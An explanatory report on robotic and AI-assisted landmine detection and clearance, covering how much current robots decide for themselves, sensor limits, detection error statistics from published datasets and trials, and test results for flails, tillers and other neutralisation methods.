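TerraCognitaBot, from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, follows a set route while recording data from a ground-penetrating radar, a metal detector and a satellite positioning receiver. A neural network corrects its course, and the robot brakes two metres before a marker cone. CNews' *Ученые МФТИ создали робота-археолога для поиска подземных объектов* (2026) reports that the researchers tested it on an archaeological site in rain, under radio interference and in grass taller than the robot, and that it collected all the data they wanted.

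The robot moves autonomously along a route a person has chosen, but it makes no decisions about detection, so the operator still has to interpret the data. The team is training a neural network to tell stones, roots and hollows from real targets, and has recorded data on various types of mine for a later version meant for humanitarian clearance.

The US Army's Standoff Robotic Explosive Hazard Detection System (SREHD) goes further by marking the ground. Its sensors include ground-penetrating radar and a metal detector (U.S. Army, *SREHD Shreds the Handheld Competition*). In the 2017 tests described in Schauer's *SREHDing explosive hazards* (2017), the system was mounted on a TALON robot that soldiers drove down test lanes with hand-held controllers. It left a trail of blue dye on ground it had found clear and could spray an X where it detected a threat.

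A robot that drove itself and chose where to spray would have three autonomous functions: moving, covering the area and detecting. It couldn't neutralise anything, so it would need no human order to do so. But people would rely on its markings to decide where to walk. An X painted over a rusty can would waste some of a deminer's time, but someone could lose a leg by following a trail marked clear that crossed a mine. The Australian vehicles were to paint white "all safe" lines to guide local people, so deciding where to paint them would affect those people's lives even though the vehicles detonated nothing. Requiring a human order to neutralise mines does not reduce this danger.

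The other awkward case is a robot that places a charge by itself and then waits for a person to fire it. SREHD comes close to this, and the full title of Schauer's article describes the system as finding and destroying explosive threats. In the tests, though, a soldier used the robot to place the charge, drove the robot back to a safe distance and fired the charge by remote control. Major Lendrick James, who helped manage the programme, told Schauer that many people misunderstand the word "autonomous", since an operator always controls where the robot goes next.

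It is less clear how much a more recent Chinese robot decides for itself. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026) reports that state television showed a humanoid from the arms manufacturer Norinco crawling under obstacles, laying a dummy demolition charge and withdrawing. In another scene, a second humanoid copied the movements of a journalist in a motion-capture suit. Norinco says its robot can also patrol autonomously, but La Nouvelle Tribune notes that nobody has independently verified this and that the filmed demonstration relied on control through the suit.

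If a robot did place the charge unaided and then wait, every function before the trigger could be autonomous and a person would still give the order to neutralise. But the robot has to work very close to the mine to place the charge, and a clumsy movement of its arm could set the mine off before anyone gave that order. A cautious team would therefore want a person to approve the approach as well as the firing.

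A flail steered by software would fit the scheme badly because, like a remotely driven flail, it would destroy mines that nobody had detected. It could neutralise many mines with no person at the controls, but that would not show whether software can find a device and rightly decide to destroy it.

### From detection to neutralisation on land

None of the fielded land machines considered so far is known to have detected and then neutralised a device without a person. A person drives the Uran-6, the MV-10, PackBot and TALON. NEO-1 has an automatic mode, but no account of it mentions a tool for neutralising anything.

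The closest approach is an American prototype for clearing unexploded munitions from large surfaces such as airfields. In June 2026, Johns Hopkins APL (2026), a university research laboratory, announced work with the US Army and Navy on software for a widely used bomb-disposal robot. The robot is meant to navigate by itself, detect and locate explosive hazards from a distance, and handle them with its arm. Christopher Korpela, a roboticist at the laboratory, said that once the system has identified a threat, it will be able to set a charge or make the device safe in some other way, and then carry on with its work.

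Taken literally, that describes nearly the whole chain. The laboratory did not say who would fire the charge. An operator could fire it by radio once the robot had moved on, as with SREHD, and each device would then require an execution order. The other ways of making a device safe leave less room for such an order, because a robot that disables a munition directly has no separate firing step at which a person could intervene, unless the designers add one. Korpela was describing a goal, and prototype development and field experiments were still under way.

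This finding covers a limited number of machines, none of them Israeli, so an exception may exist. The Russian and Chinese examples stop well short of autonomous neutralisation, but they are little evidence of what those countries' armies keep out of public view. Ukraine planned to buy more than 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press. It is buying them so fast that a unit at the front may well have tried autonomous neutralisation without any ministry announcing it.

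The hard part of having a robot fire by itself is making its detector's signal reliable enough to act on. Triggering is probably not what holds developers back, since connecting the detector to a firing circuit would be easy compared with building the rest of the machine. A pressure mine already senses a weight and explodes with no person involved, using a few simple parts.

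## Reconnaissance and detection by machines, and how often they err

A sensor can detect only the devices it passes over. A machine can therefore miss a mine because its sensor failed to respond or because the machine never searched that ground.

### Leaving no strip unsearched

Robots and drones mostly search a field in parallel strips, each as wide as the sensor can cover in one pass. Ships search the seabed with sonar in the same pattern. Planning software sets the route, and the machine follows it from one waypoint (a point with set coordinates) to the next. Jackson's *Dropla mine countermeasures* describes drones and ground vehicles that work this way for Dropla, a company with a test site in Ukraine. The ground vehicles receive their waypoints from a control station and do little planning of their own.

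If the robot drives round a tree or a wrecked car and carries on, it leaves a patch of ground behind the obstacle that no sensor has covered. The software then has to send the robot back from the other side or record the patch as unsearched.

Position errors cause gaps even in an open field. A robot whose sensor searches a strip 1.3 metres wide, as NEO-1's does, would cover a square field with sides of 100 metres in 77 passes if it kept perfectly to its lines. If it can stray by up to 5 centimetres to either side, two neighbouring passes can drift apart by 10 centimetres, so the strips have to overlap by at least that much, and the robot needs 84 passes. An error of up to 30 centimetres requires an overlap of 60 centimetres and 142 passes, nearly twice as many as with no error. Once the error reaches 65 centimetres, the required overlap is as wide as the strip, and no plan of this kind can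 guarantee that the robot covers everything.

Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, so robots that search narrow strips need correction signals, usually from a nearby base station, to reduce the error to a few centimetres. Jamming removes this precision. Dropla was developing a more expensive ground vehicle that could navigate between waypoints under jamming, and planned to have its drones navigate by camera and laser scanner. SREHD marked the ground with blue dye, which also helps because the next pass can follow the visible edge of the last one.

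Drones have another source of error because the camera moves with the aircraft. At a height of 10 metres, a tilt of five degrees shifts the centre of the picture by almost 90 centimetres. Stabilised camera mounts correct much of this, and survey pilots take pictures that overlap generously.

If the gaps between the 77 strips averaged 10 centimetres, the robot would leave 760 square metres, or 7.6 per cent of the field, unsearched, and even a better sensor would miss any mines there.

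Position error also matters after a detection, because a deminer has to return to the spot. If the recorded position is accurate to 10 centimetres, the deminer has to examine a circle of about 0.03 square metres. With an error of one metre, the circle grows to about three square metres and may contain several pieces of scrap as well as the mine.

A robot must record where it has searched as well as what it has found. If a map shows an area with no marked mines, the robot may have searched there without a signal or never reached it, and a deminer has to treat these two cases very differently. The record should include the sensor, its settings, and the height and speed of each pass, because a drone that photographs a field from 20 metres has not searched it for buried mines. With a good record, if a technician discovers that the detector failed at eleven o'clock, the robot can repeat only the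 strips it covered after that.

Dropla shows its results to deminers in augmented-reality goggles, which lay a map over the wearer's view of the ground. Yellow and red zones mark medium and high threat, and green marks the paths the ground vehicles have driven. The company treats the green paths as physically confirmed safe, but its chief executive, V'yacheslav Shvaydak, told Jackson that people must manually check land after the company's flail vehicle has swept it. Such a map also needs a separate colour for ground that no sensor has covered, or deminers may assume that a machine has searched it and found nothing.

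### What each sensor responds to

Cameras can detect a device only if it or some trace of it shows on the surface. They can detect many scattered munitions, which lie on the surface where they fell. To find buried devices, a machine needs a sensor that responds to metal or to some other difference between the device and the soil.

**Visible-light cameras** record shape, colour and texture. They are cheap and light, and a person can check their pictures, but they fail to show mines hidden by leaves, tall grass, shadow or darkness. A camera may reveal a buried mine by showing freshly dug soil. Dropla also uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures the shape of the ground, to find such disturbances. Rain and new growth gradually remove these traces, so looking for them is less useful in old minefields.

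**Thermal cameras** detect the heat a surface gives off. A mine and the soil around it warm and cool at different speeds, so one is often warmer than the other. A large mine near the surface can also change the temperature of the soil above it. Shvaydak said a difference of two degrees Celsius can be enough to indicate a possible mine. But whichever is warmer in the afternoon may be cooler by dawn, and the contrast disappears when their temperatures cross. Vegetation blocks the view, and thermal pictures usually have far fewer pixels than colour ones.

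**Metal detectors** use a coil to send a changing magnetic field into the ground. The field makes electric currents flow in any metal nearby, and the detector picks up the field those currents produce. Like the detector on the farm track, a robot's detector can miss plastic mines and give false alarms on scrap metal. Iron minerals in some soils also produce a signal.

Magnetometers measure the small distortions that iron and steel cause in the Earth's magnetic field, without sending a signal into the ground. They work well from drones and can detect large bombs buried too deep for a metal detector. They do not respond to plastic, and a large, deep object can look much like a small, shallow one. A big piece of scrap can also hide a mine. According to Shvaydak, 50 kilograms of metal produce a disturbance three to six metres across, and a smaller device inside that area may go unnoticed.

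Ground-penetrating radar sends radio waves into the soil and records echoes from places where the material changes. It can detect plastic mines, but stones, roots and air pockets also produce echoes. Wet soil weakens and scatters the waves. Shvaydak considers the radar useless when soil moisture exceeds 70 per cent, and he thinks it works well in Ukraine only during a short season of warm, dry weather. This is a serious limitation because he estimates that plastic anti-personnel mines make up 80 per cent of the targets that surveys miss, and radar is the sensor best suited to finding them.

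Radar also has trouble with very shallow objects, as Vivoli, Capineri and Bertini point out in *HoloMine* (2025). They use holographic radar, which compares the reflected wave with the one it sent out and builds a picture of the object's shape from the difference. Operators can interpret this picture more easily than ordinary radar echoes. However, the waves reach only 10 to 20 centimetres into the soil, and the radar takes nearly three minutes to scan an area of 30 by 30 centimetres.

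Since no sensor works everywhere, developers combine them. SIGNAL Media's *Robotics Researchers Take a Groundbreaking Approach to Land Mine Detection* describes a system developed by American, Italian and Ukrainian researchers. Cameras and lidar look for tripwires and devices on the surface. A metal detector and a conventional radar then search for buried objects, and a holographic radar examines only the most suspicious spots. The group originally planned a separate robot for each set of sensors, but now swaps the sets on a single robot. The robot can search one square metre in just under two minutes, so it would need about 333 hours for a field of 10,000 square metres.

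### A field with ten mines

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The probability of detection is the share of devices present that the detector detects. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms per square metre.

The probability of detection and the false alarm rate are linked because sensor data rarely show clearly whether a mine is present. The software calculates a score for each spot, such as the strength of the echo or how closely a shape resembles a mine, and signals when the score exceeds a threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the software signals more of the faint mines but also more of the nails. A manufacturer can therefore advertise almost any probability of detection if it omits the false alarm rate at the same setting. Improving both at once requires better data or better software.

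Suppose a robot with a metal detector searches a field of 10,000 square metres that contains ten mines. The detector has a 95 per cent probability of detecting each mine and gives one false alarm for every 20 square metres. On average, it will detect 9.5 mines, miss 0.5 and give 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2 per cent of its signals will come from mines.

These figures are invented, but their ratio of about 53 false alarms for each mine found is not especially pessimistic. Shvaydak gives a ratio of around 100 to one for the type of metal detector that Dropla uses.

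Suppose a radar rechecks every spot the metal detector has flagged and dismisses nine out of ten false alarms. The benefit depends on whether the radar also dismisses some of the mines.

| | Metal detector alone | With a radar that dismisses no mines | With a radar that dismisses 5% of the mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines found, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Mines missed, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
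| False alarms | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of signals that are mines | 1.9% | 16% | 15% |

The recheck saves the team 450 excavations, but more than four out of five remaining signals are scrap. A machine that destroyed whatever it detected would detonate about five charges on scrap for every mine, compared with more than 50 if it relied on the metal detector alone.

The radar cannot find the mines that the metal detector missed, because it never scans those spots, and it may also miss some that the detector found. To find more mines, the team would have to scan the whole field with the radar too and investigate every signal from either sensor. If each sensor missed 5 per cent of the mines independently, both would miss only one mine in 400. In practice their errors are unlikely to be independent, since a small plastic mine in wet soil is hard for both to detect. The team would also have to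 deal with false alarms from both sensors.

Scanning time is another reason to use a slow sensor only for rechecks. At three minutes a scan, Vivoli and colleagues' holographic radar would take more than 5,000 hours to cover the field, but only about 25 hours to examine the 510 spots where the metal detector had signalled. Each scan is only 30 centimetres wide, so the radar may miss the object if the recorded position is off by more than about 15 centimetres.

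If the detector misses each mine independently with a probability of 5 per cent, an average of half a missed mine per field means that about 40 per cent of such fields will still contain at least one mine after the search. Reducing that to one field in a hundred would require a detection probability of 99.9 per cent. Gaps in coverage add to the number of missed mines. The 760 unsearched square metres from the earlier example raise the average from 0.5 to 1.2.

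To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector finds at least 99 per cent of mines, a tester needs it to find 299 test mines in a row. To show that it finds at least 99.9 per cent, the tester needs it to find about 3,000 in a row. Those results would apply only to the kinds of mine, soil and weather in the test.

### Cameras on familiar and unfamiliar ground

Studies of mine detection in camera images use slightly different measures. Recall is the share of marked mines that the software detects, and is the closest equivalent to the probability of detection. Precision is the share of the software's signals that are mines. In the invented field, it was 1.9 per cent.

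Precision depends heavily on how many mines there are to find. If the invented field held 1,000 mines instead of ten, the same metal detector would have a precision of 66 per cent. Test images usually contain far more mines than real ground does, so precision measured in a study is a poor guide to how many false alarms a deminer would face.

Many studies also combine precision and recall in a score called mean average precision, or mAP. It summarises the two measures across all possible thresholds and averages the result over the types of object. A perfect detector scores 1, or 100 per cent. In the version that most of these studies use, the software must also draw a box around the mine, and the area this box shares with the mine's true box must be at least half of the total area the two cover.

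*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how a change of terrain affects detection. The researchers used 33,771 colour images of two small anti-personnel mines, the PFM-1 "butterfly" and the star-shaped PMA-2. All the mines were inert or replicas and lay on the surface. The researchers trained 35 versions of detection software on images from Italy, then tested each one on new Italian images and images from the United States.

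All 35 did worse on the American images. The version with the best Italian score, YOLOv12-Small, fell from 0.908 to 0.470 mAP. Its recall fell from 0.847 to 0.397, so it missed about 60 per cent of the marked mines, up from about 15 per cent. RF-DETR-Large held up best, falling from 0.880 to 0.799 mAP, but it still missed about a third of the American mines. It was also slower, at 22 images a second compared with 401. Larger versions of the same software did not consistently do better on the new ground.

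On the American images, 98 per cent of the signals from a version called D-FINE-XLarge were correct, but it found only 36 per cent of the mines. An operator checking its signals would see hardly any mistakes and might come to trust the software, because nothing on the screen would show the mines it had missed.

Terrain alone does not explain the drop. The American images also differed in camera angle, distance, and the size and colour of the mines, and Lekhak and colleagues could not separate these causes. Recall per image also differs from the probability of finding a mine, because a robot that captures a mine in several images has several chances to detect it, although the same tuft of grass may hide the mine in all of them.

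Lekhak and colleagues also found serious errors in the original dataset. The people who labelled it had left some visible mines unmarked, marked empty ground as mines, and swapped the labels of the two mine types in the American part. Correcting the swap alone raised the average score of one family of detectors on those images from about 10 to 35 per cent, so earlier results on the same images had understated how well the software performed. The large drop between countries remained after the corrections. They conclude that colour images can guide a survey but cannot be the basis for declaring land safe.

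Height, season and time of day also affect detection. For *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025), Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká flew a drone with a colour and a thermal camera over 21 inert surface mines at one site in Kansas. They flew in January and May, at three times of day, and tested detection at heights of 5 to 20 metres. They then blended the two kinds of image in 11 proportions, from pure colour to pure thermal.

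Recall fell from 76.6 per cent at 5 metres to 41.3 per cent at 20 metres. With the same camera, a drone at 20 metres photographs a strip four times as wide as at 5 metres, so it covers the ground faster but misses well over half of the mines, even though they lie in the open. Height had a stronger effect in some conditions, such as at noon in May, when mAP fell from 95.0 per cent at 5 metres to 45.5 per cent at 20 metres.

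Adding thermal images to colour images barely improved detection. Mean average precision (mAP) across the types of mine was 51.1 per cent for colour images alone, 51.2 per cent for the best blend of the two and 14.5 per cent for thermal images alone. Thermal cameras may still help with buried mines or on night flights, as the study tested neither. The thermal camera also had only about one twenty-fourth as many pixels as the colour camera.

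Anti-vehicle mines were much easier to detect than anti-personnel mines, with scores of about 62 and 19 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the study's headline score of 86.8 per cent for its best software. None of the four groups of mines averaged that high, and Gallagher and colleagues report a mean of 41.8 per cent across the groups for the same software. The comparisons between heights and between types of mine are therefore more useful than the headline score.

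The best software reached 96.5 per cent after training on images from both months, compared with 92.4 per cent for May alone and 84.6 per cent for January alone. The January set was much smaller, so the difference is not only due to the season. All the test images came from the site used for training, so the study does not show how well the software would work in another country.

The images come from a public dataset. *AMLID* (Gallagher and Oughton, 2025) describes the dataset but does not test any detector on it. It contains 12,078 images, but each view appears in all 11 blends, so there are 1,098 different views. The soil is much the same throughout, and about four fifths of the marked mines are anti-vehicle mines. Gallagher and Oughton warn that software trained on these images may need further training before use on different terrain.

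Ground robots get closer to the mines, but plants can hide the mines from their sensors. For *MineInsight*, Malizia, Hamesse and colleagues (2025) laid out 15 types of inert mine and 20 everyday objects, such as drink cans and crumpled bottles, on three tracks covered with leaves and vegetation. They did not bury the mines, yet many were barely visible in the pictures. To label the objects correctly in the pictures, the researchers had to put a printed tag at each one, drive the robot past to record the positions, and remove the tags before the real runs.

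The team then tried software trained on the original SULAND images. It did not detect mines reliably, even after the researchers artificially varied the training images to prepare it for new conditions. They give no recall or false alarm figures for this test. The errors that Lekhak and colleagues later found in the SULAND labels may have contributed, but the test also included types of mine that were missing from the training images.

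The robot carried some of its cameras on an arm, which let it look behind plants from several angles. It drove along the 15-metre tracks at 0.2 metres a second, but stopping about every metre to look around with the arm reduced its average speed to 0.054 metres a second. Malizia and colleagues recorded all the data during one overcast autumn campaign, so even this more realistic dataset covers a narrow range of conditions.

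### Recognising a buried object

Good test data on buried mines is hard to obtain because researchers have to bury each object, wait for the soil to settle and then hope the object has not moved. Vivoli and colleagues avoided this by scanning 13 objects in the air and 50 patches of real soil outdoors, then merging the two sets of scans. The objects included replica mines, a stone, a crumpled can and pieces of pottery. Merging the scans produced 41,800 synthetic images of buried objects.

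Vivoli and colleagues trained several kinds of image-recognition software to tell mines from other objects and scored them with F1, which is high only if both precision and recall are high. The best F1 was 69.3 per cent, which they call unsatisfactory for mine detection. When the software had to name the object from 13 possibilities, the best score was only 24.7 per cent, although random guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time.

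Both scores could improve, since the software used only the strength of the reflected signal. But the test may have been easier than detecting objects in real ground, because adding a scan made in air to a scan of soil does not fully reproduce how damp or uneven soil distorts the radar waves around an object. The researchers did compare some synthetic images with scans of objects they had buried, and used the comparison to choose how strongly to blend the air and soil scans.

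The low score for identifying objects matters most for a machine meant to neutralise what it finds, because the machine would have to act without a person uncovering the object first.

### Military trials and a company's claims

Armies have tested detection software outdoors but have published little about its errors. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran a trial for the British Army over several weeks in Essex. Soldiers from a bomb-disposal regiment used small drones to search varied terrain for dozens of replica mines and munitions. The drones sent their data to operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify the objects. New Atlas' *AI-powered drones make mine clearing faster and safer* names the project Ground Area Reconnaissance and Assurance (GARA) and reports that the drones carried visible-light cameras, thermal cameras and magnetometers.

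The UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* calls the trial a success and says the army could quickly retrain the software to recognise new threats. Quick retraining is valuable when an enemy introduces a new mine or a unit moves to different terrain, the situation in which the SULAND detectors failed. But the government published neither a probability of detection nor a false alarm rate. "Dozens" of replicas would also be too few to establish a very high detection rate. Even if the drones had found all of 60 replicas, the army could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that they detect at least 95 per cent of such replicas under those conditions. The government planned further trials before buying equipment for soldiers.

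The US Army's equivalent for ground vehicles is a sensor package called the Ground-based Multi-Mission Payload. Researchers demonstrated it at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, in April 2026 on a military vehicle, a robot dog and an eight-wheeled robotic carrier. Its software detects and classifies possible devices and puts them on a digital map that the crew and the command post share.

Lafontaine reports that the system cuts hours of manual scanning to milliseconds, but the army has published no error rates for it, and its speed does not indicate how many devices it misses. The researchers still had to test it on different soils and in other climates, including heat, dust, snow and dense foliage. Until they do, the demonstration in Virginia is weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere.

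Dropla's drones carry cameras, magnetometers, metal detectors and radar. Shvaydak told Jackson that together they survey 30 hectares a day at the Ukrainian test site. Software then takes about five hours to map an area of that size. According to the company, the drones identify 5 per cent of the suspected land as dangerous and mark the rest as safe with 80 per cent confidence, which ground vehicles then raise to 98 per cent.

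The company's figures are hard to interpret because it does not define "confidence". If it means that 80 per cent of the areas marked safe contain no mines, one in five of those areas still contains them. Shvaydak also says that only 2.5 to 5 per cent of suspected land normally turns out to be hazardous. Marking all of the land safe without a survey would therefore be right for at least 95 per cent of it, but would miss every mine. So even a figure of 98 per cent does not show how well the sensors work, unless it refers to the share of mines found.

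Shvaydak also makes the stronger claim that the system can identify standard land mines with 100 per cent certainty. In the same interview, he calls mine detection an unsolved technical problem and expects that only quantum sensors and computers will separate safe from unsafe land with complete accuracy.

Dropla has a test site with live munitions buried at known positions, which most of the studies lack. The company uses the site to train its software. It could also use it to measure how many of the munitions its machines detect and how many false alarms they give per square metre, but Jackson's article contains neither figure.

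## Neutralisation methods and what each needs to know about the device

A flail can destroy a mine that every sensor has missed, because it beats the whole strip of ground. A technician taking a bomb apart has to know fairly well how it works. The other methods require more knowledge than flailing but less than taking the device apart, and the table orders them by how much the team has to know beforehand.

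| Method | What the team must know | What can go wrong | Whether the team can undo the error | Who controls it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plough | Where the lane should run | Live mines end up beside the lane | Yes, by clearing the edges later | A driver, on board or at a distance |
| Roller | Which ground to press, and that it is empty of people | Mines with a failed fuse stay in place | Yes, by searching again | A driver, on board or at a distance |
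| Line charge | Which strip to blast, and that nobody is near it | Some mines survive, others break up and scatter | Surviving mines yes, blast damage no | A crew fires it |
| Flail or tiller | Which ground to work, and that it is empty of people | The tool misses, breaks, buries or throws mines | Mostly, by searching again, but a thrown mine is hard to find | A driver, on board or at a distance |
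| Destruction in place | The device's position and what is around it | The blast hits people, walls or pipes, or scatters explosive | Scattered explosive yes, blast damage no | A person fires the charge, which a robot may have placed |
| Disruptor | The device's type and condition | The device explodes | No | Usually an operator at a distance |
| Burning out | The device's type and condition | The fire turns into an explosion | No | Usually a person at a distance |
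| Removal | The type, the condition and whether movement could set it off | The device explodes when somebody lifts it | No | A person, by hand or with a remote arm |

### Treating the whole strip

A mine plough pushes mines aside without destroying them. Weevil, a prototype that Dstl and Pearson Engineering built on a Warrior vehicle, clears a lane this way so that troops can drive through (Fiorenza, 2025, *Dstl and Pearson Engineering unveil new British Army robotic mine plough*). The mines stay live along both edges of the lane, so the method is good enough for a military breach but doesn't make the land safe to farm.

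A roller presses heavy discs into the ground, so it sets off only pressure mines in working order. In *A Study of Mechanical Application in Demining* (2004), the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), which advises clearance organisations, judged rollers unsuitable for clearance but good for finding where a minefield begins. A line charge is a long string of explosive that a crew throws across the minefield, usually with a rocket, and then detonates. It works in seconds, but some mines have fuses that a brief blast doesn't set off.

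Flails are more thorough, and their faults come from how the chains move. Each chain strikes the ground, then drags through the soil before swinging up again. The blow can detonate or break a mine, and the shock may travel far enough through the soil to do so without the chain touching it. GICHD, relying on a largely theoretical Canadian study, attributes most of the faults to the dragging. A dragging chain buckles and skips small patches of ground, can catch a mine and throw it, and loosens soil that covers whatever the flail has missed. Working 20 centimetres deep loosens about twice as much soil as working at 10, and the loose layer could be thick enough to hide mines from some of the metal detectors of the time.

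Chain flails also skipped patches of ground in laboratory tests with high-speed video. None of the three tested left a consistently cleared path after one pass, and *Evaluation of Landmine Clearing Mechanisms* (2005) concludes that a flail has to go over a minefield several times.

A tiller affects only what its teeth can reach. It also pushes a ridge of loose earth ahead of it, and operators in Bosnia and Croatia told GICHD that a mine can roll along in this ridge to the edge of the field. Others in the industry thought this was a minor problem. DOK-ING's Marjanović told Petrov that flails suit surface mines and tillers suit buried ones, which is why the MV-10 carries both.

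Excavation is slower but leaves less doubt that the ground is clear. An armoured loader digs up the suspect soil to a set depth and either spreads it on a hard surface for deminers to search or feeds it into a sieve or rock crusher. GICHD found no dispute that ground treated this way was clear to the depth dug. With the sieve or the hard surface, a person still has to deal with each device found.

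### Test results by soil and depth

The most detailed figures come from tests under a common European procedure, in which a machine works through lanes of sand, gravel and topsoil, each with 50 dummy mines at each of three depths. The German Army tested the Mini MineWolf, an 8-tonne remote-controlled machine, with both a flail and a tiller in 2007. *Testing the Effectiveness and Survivability of the Mini MineWolf* (Sponfeldner, 2008) reports the results. Sponfeldner worked for the manufacturer. SWEDEC, the Swedish military's demining centre, tested the 12-tonne Digger D-250 with a tiller in 2014. *CWA 15044 Test and Evaluation of Digger D-250* (Lönnefelt and Larsson, 2014) describes that test, which the manufacturer requested and partly paid for.

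The table gives the number of mines neutralised out of 50. The last column shows how many of the Digger's mines actually exploded.

| Soil and depth | Mini MineWolf, flail | Mini MineWolf, tiller | Digger, tiller | Digger, exploded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand, surface | 50 | 47 | 46 | 39 |
| Sand, 10 cm | 50 | 48 | 49 | 47 |
| Sand, deepest | 50 | 49 | 49 | 44 |
| Gravel, surface | 50 | 50 | 49 | 45 |
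| Gravel, 10 cm | 49 | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| Gravel, deepest | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Topsoil, surface | 50 | 50 | 49 | 11 |
| Topsoil, 10 cm | 50 | 49 | 50 | 43 |
| Topsoil, deepest | 49 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| Total out of 450 | 448 | 441 | 441 | 375 |

The greatest depth was 20 centimetres for the Mini MineWolf and 15 centimetres for the Digger. The flail neutralised 99.6 per cent of the mines, and each tiller neutralised 98 per cent. The tillers did worst on mines lying on sand, because sand gives way and lets a mine slip aside.

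Of the 50 mines at the surface of the topsoil, only 11 exploded. In another 38 the detonator came off the main charge, which Lönnefelt and Larsson also count as "neutralised" because the mine can no longer work. They suspect that the tiller catches a loosely held mine by its edge and turns it over instead of pressing on the detonator. Over the whole test the machine left behind nine intact mines and 66 live detonators loose in the soil. A child who picked up one of these detonators could lose fingers, though a soldier driving over one would hardly notice it.

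In the invented field with ten mines, a tiller that neutralises 98 per cent would leave 0.2 live mines on average, compared with the 0.5 that the metal detector missed. So on prepared ground, a good tiller leaves fewer live mines than a fairly good detector, without detecting anything. About 18 per cent of fields tilled this way would still contain at least one live mine.

Prepared ground, however, is much easier to clear than a minefield. The lanes are flat and free of rocks and roots, and the dummies have fresh detonators or electronic sensors in place of an old fuse. The procedure also confines the dummies to the middle half of the tool's width. ITEP's *Lessons Learned TE Demining Machine Part 2* (2009), guidance from an international testing programme, explains that a flail cuts unevenly at its edges and that operators normally overlap their passes to compensate. An operator who overlaps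 too little will leave mines near the edges of a pass, and the test cannot measure this because it places no dummies there.

GICHD wanted at least 800 targets for each machine. An earlier Swedish trial met that standard, with 900 dummies for each of two flails and a tiller. The choice of machine had a statistically significant effect on the share of mines that exploded, but soil and depth did not. The tiller, called Mine-Guzzler, detonated the smallest share. It then detonated all ten mines on a patch with vegetation, a larger share than either flail, though ten mines are too few to prove much.

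### What happens in real minefields

Croatia requires a second search after a machine has worked the ground, so its records show what the machines left. In 2002, machines and the teams that followed them encountered 2,004 mines. The machines had detonated 63 per cent of these, damaged 33 per cent and left 4 per cent untouched. All the untouched mines had been left by vegetation cutters, which don't dig. This is a good result for flails and tillers, but the records don't give the condition of the damaged mines and can't include mines that the second search also missed.

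McLean, Sargisson and colleagues (2006) report in *Throwing Out Mines* that some other operators put the clearance rate of flails at only 50 to 60 per cent. They think the main reason is the age of the mines. The chains can pass over an old mine whose firing mechanism has failed without setting it off, and the mine may still look intact. Inspectors then record it as missed because taking it apart to check would be dangerous. At that rate, four or five of the ten mines in the invented field would remain, some of them probably harmless. McLean and colleagues conclude that flails deserve a bigger role than preparing the ground for deminers. Their explanation is plausible, but a deminer who finds an intact-looking mine still has to treat it as live.

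The Lebanon Mine Action Center (LMAC) takes the opposite view in its national standard, *NMAS 09.50*. According to the standard, machines are rarely reliable at setting off pressure mines and very rarely set off other munitions, so a search must follow wherever the team expects any explosive hazard. Local ground helps to explain this caution. GICHD found that stones of about five centimetres or more shield the mines beneath them, and the clearance operation in southern Lebanon barred flails from attempting full clearance. *Global SOPs Chap 8 Mechanical demining*, a set of working procedures, describes a worse result, in which two machines exposed or detonated some anti-vehicle mines but left all the smaller anti-personnel mines behind.

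A flail can also move a mine into previously safe ground. To measure how far, McLean and colleagues ran a small DOK-ING flail, the MV-4, over unbreakable plastic discs the size of mines. Of the 555 discs they could trace, most stayed close to where they started, but 12 flew more than nine metres, including one that flew 65. Operators of this machine routinely kept a safety distance of 50 metres.

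The discs could not break, so the results apply only to mines that survive the flail. If 2 per cent of mines survive and behave like the discs, about one mine in 2,300 would fly more than nine metres. It might land in a strip deminers have already finished. The MV-4 threw more discs to the right than to the left, so the researchers suggest routing it with its right side facing ground it has not yet worked.

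A second search can correct most of these errors, as long as someone pays for it and it happens before people return. The machine's record won't show where to search, because a flail gets no signal from a mine it leaves behind.

### Exploding a device where it lies

To destroy a device in place, the team must know where it is so that they can set the charge close by, and must judge what the explosion would do to the surroundings. Knowing the type of device helps them judge the effects, but if they are unsure, they can assume the largest likely explosion and clear people from a wider area.

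The HALO Trust, a clearance charity, estimated that in Afghanistan an average of 25 minutes passed between a deminer finding a buried mine and the mine being destroyed in place. That is shorter than the hour or two assumed for the farm track, where the team also has to move people and post sentries.

A team that blew up everything its detector picked up, without identifying it first, would spend nearly all its time on scrap. At 25 minutes each, the 510 signals in the invented field would take more than 200 hours to clear. The radar recheck leaves roughly 60 signals, which would take about 25 hours. Blowing up a tin can does no harm if the surroundings are empty, but any charge set off above a gas main does a great deal of harm, even if the object was a mine. Sometimes the charge only breaks up the device, and the team then has to collect the scattered explosive and look for the fuse.

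The SREHD tests showed that a robot controlled by a soldier can already place the charge. The surroundings are harder for a machine to judge. A camera can show a wall or a person in the open, but not a pipe under the road or people sheltering in a cellar.

### Disrupting, burning out or removing a device

Where an explosion would be unacceptable, the team can try to break the device apart with a disruptor, burn out its explosive or take it away. These methods require the most knowledge because they work only if the device behaves as the team expects. A corroded fuse may go off at a touch, and some devices have a second trigger designed to set them off when someone tries to move them. The team therefore has to plan for an explosion even when it intends to prevent one.

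In the four-day Dstl trial, robot dogs inspected improvised bombs and fired disruptors at them in simulated scenarios, according to Forces News' *Detect, identify, destroy*. ADS's *Dstl trials bomb disposal robots* (2025) reports that the trial also used sensors on the robots to identify threats remotely, and drones whose software detected threats and people without help. The trial shows that a legged robot, which is useful on stairs, can carry and fire a disruptor, but it does not show that software chose when to fire.

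An operator controls the robots that British teams are receiving. *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*, an announcement by DE&S, the defence ministry's purchasing body, describes an order for 50 L3Harris T4 robots under a £32 million project. The T4 has high-definition cameras and relays some sense of touch to the operator's hand.

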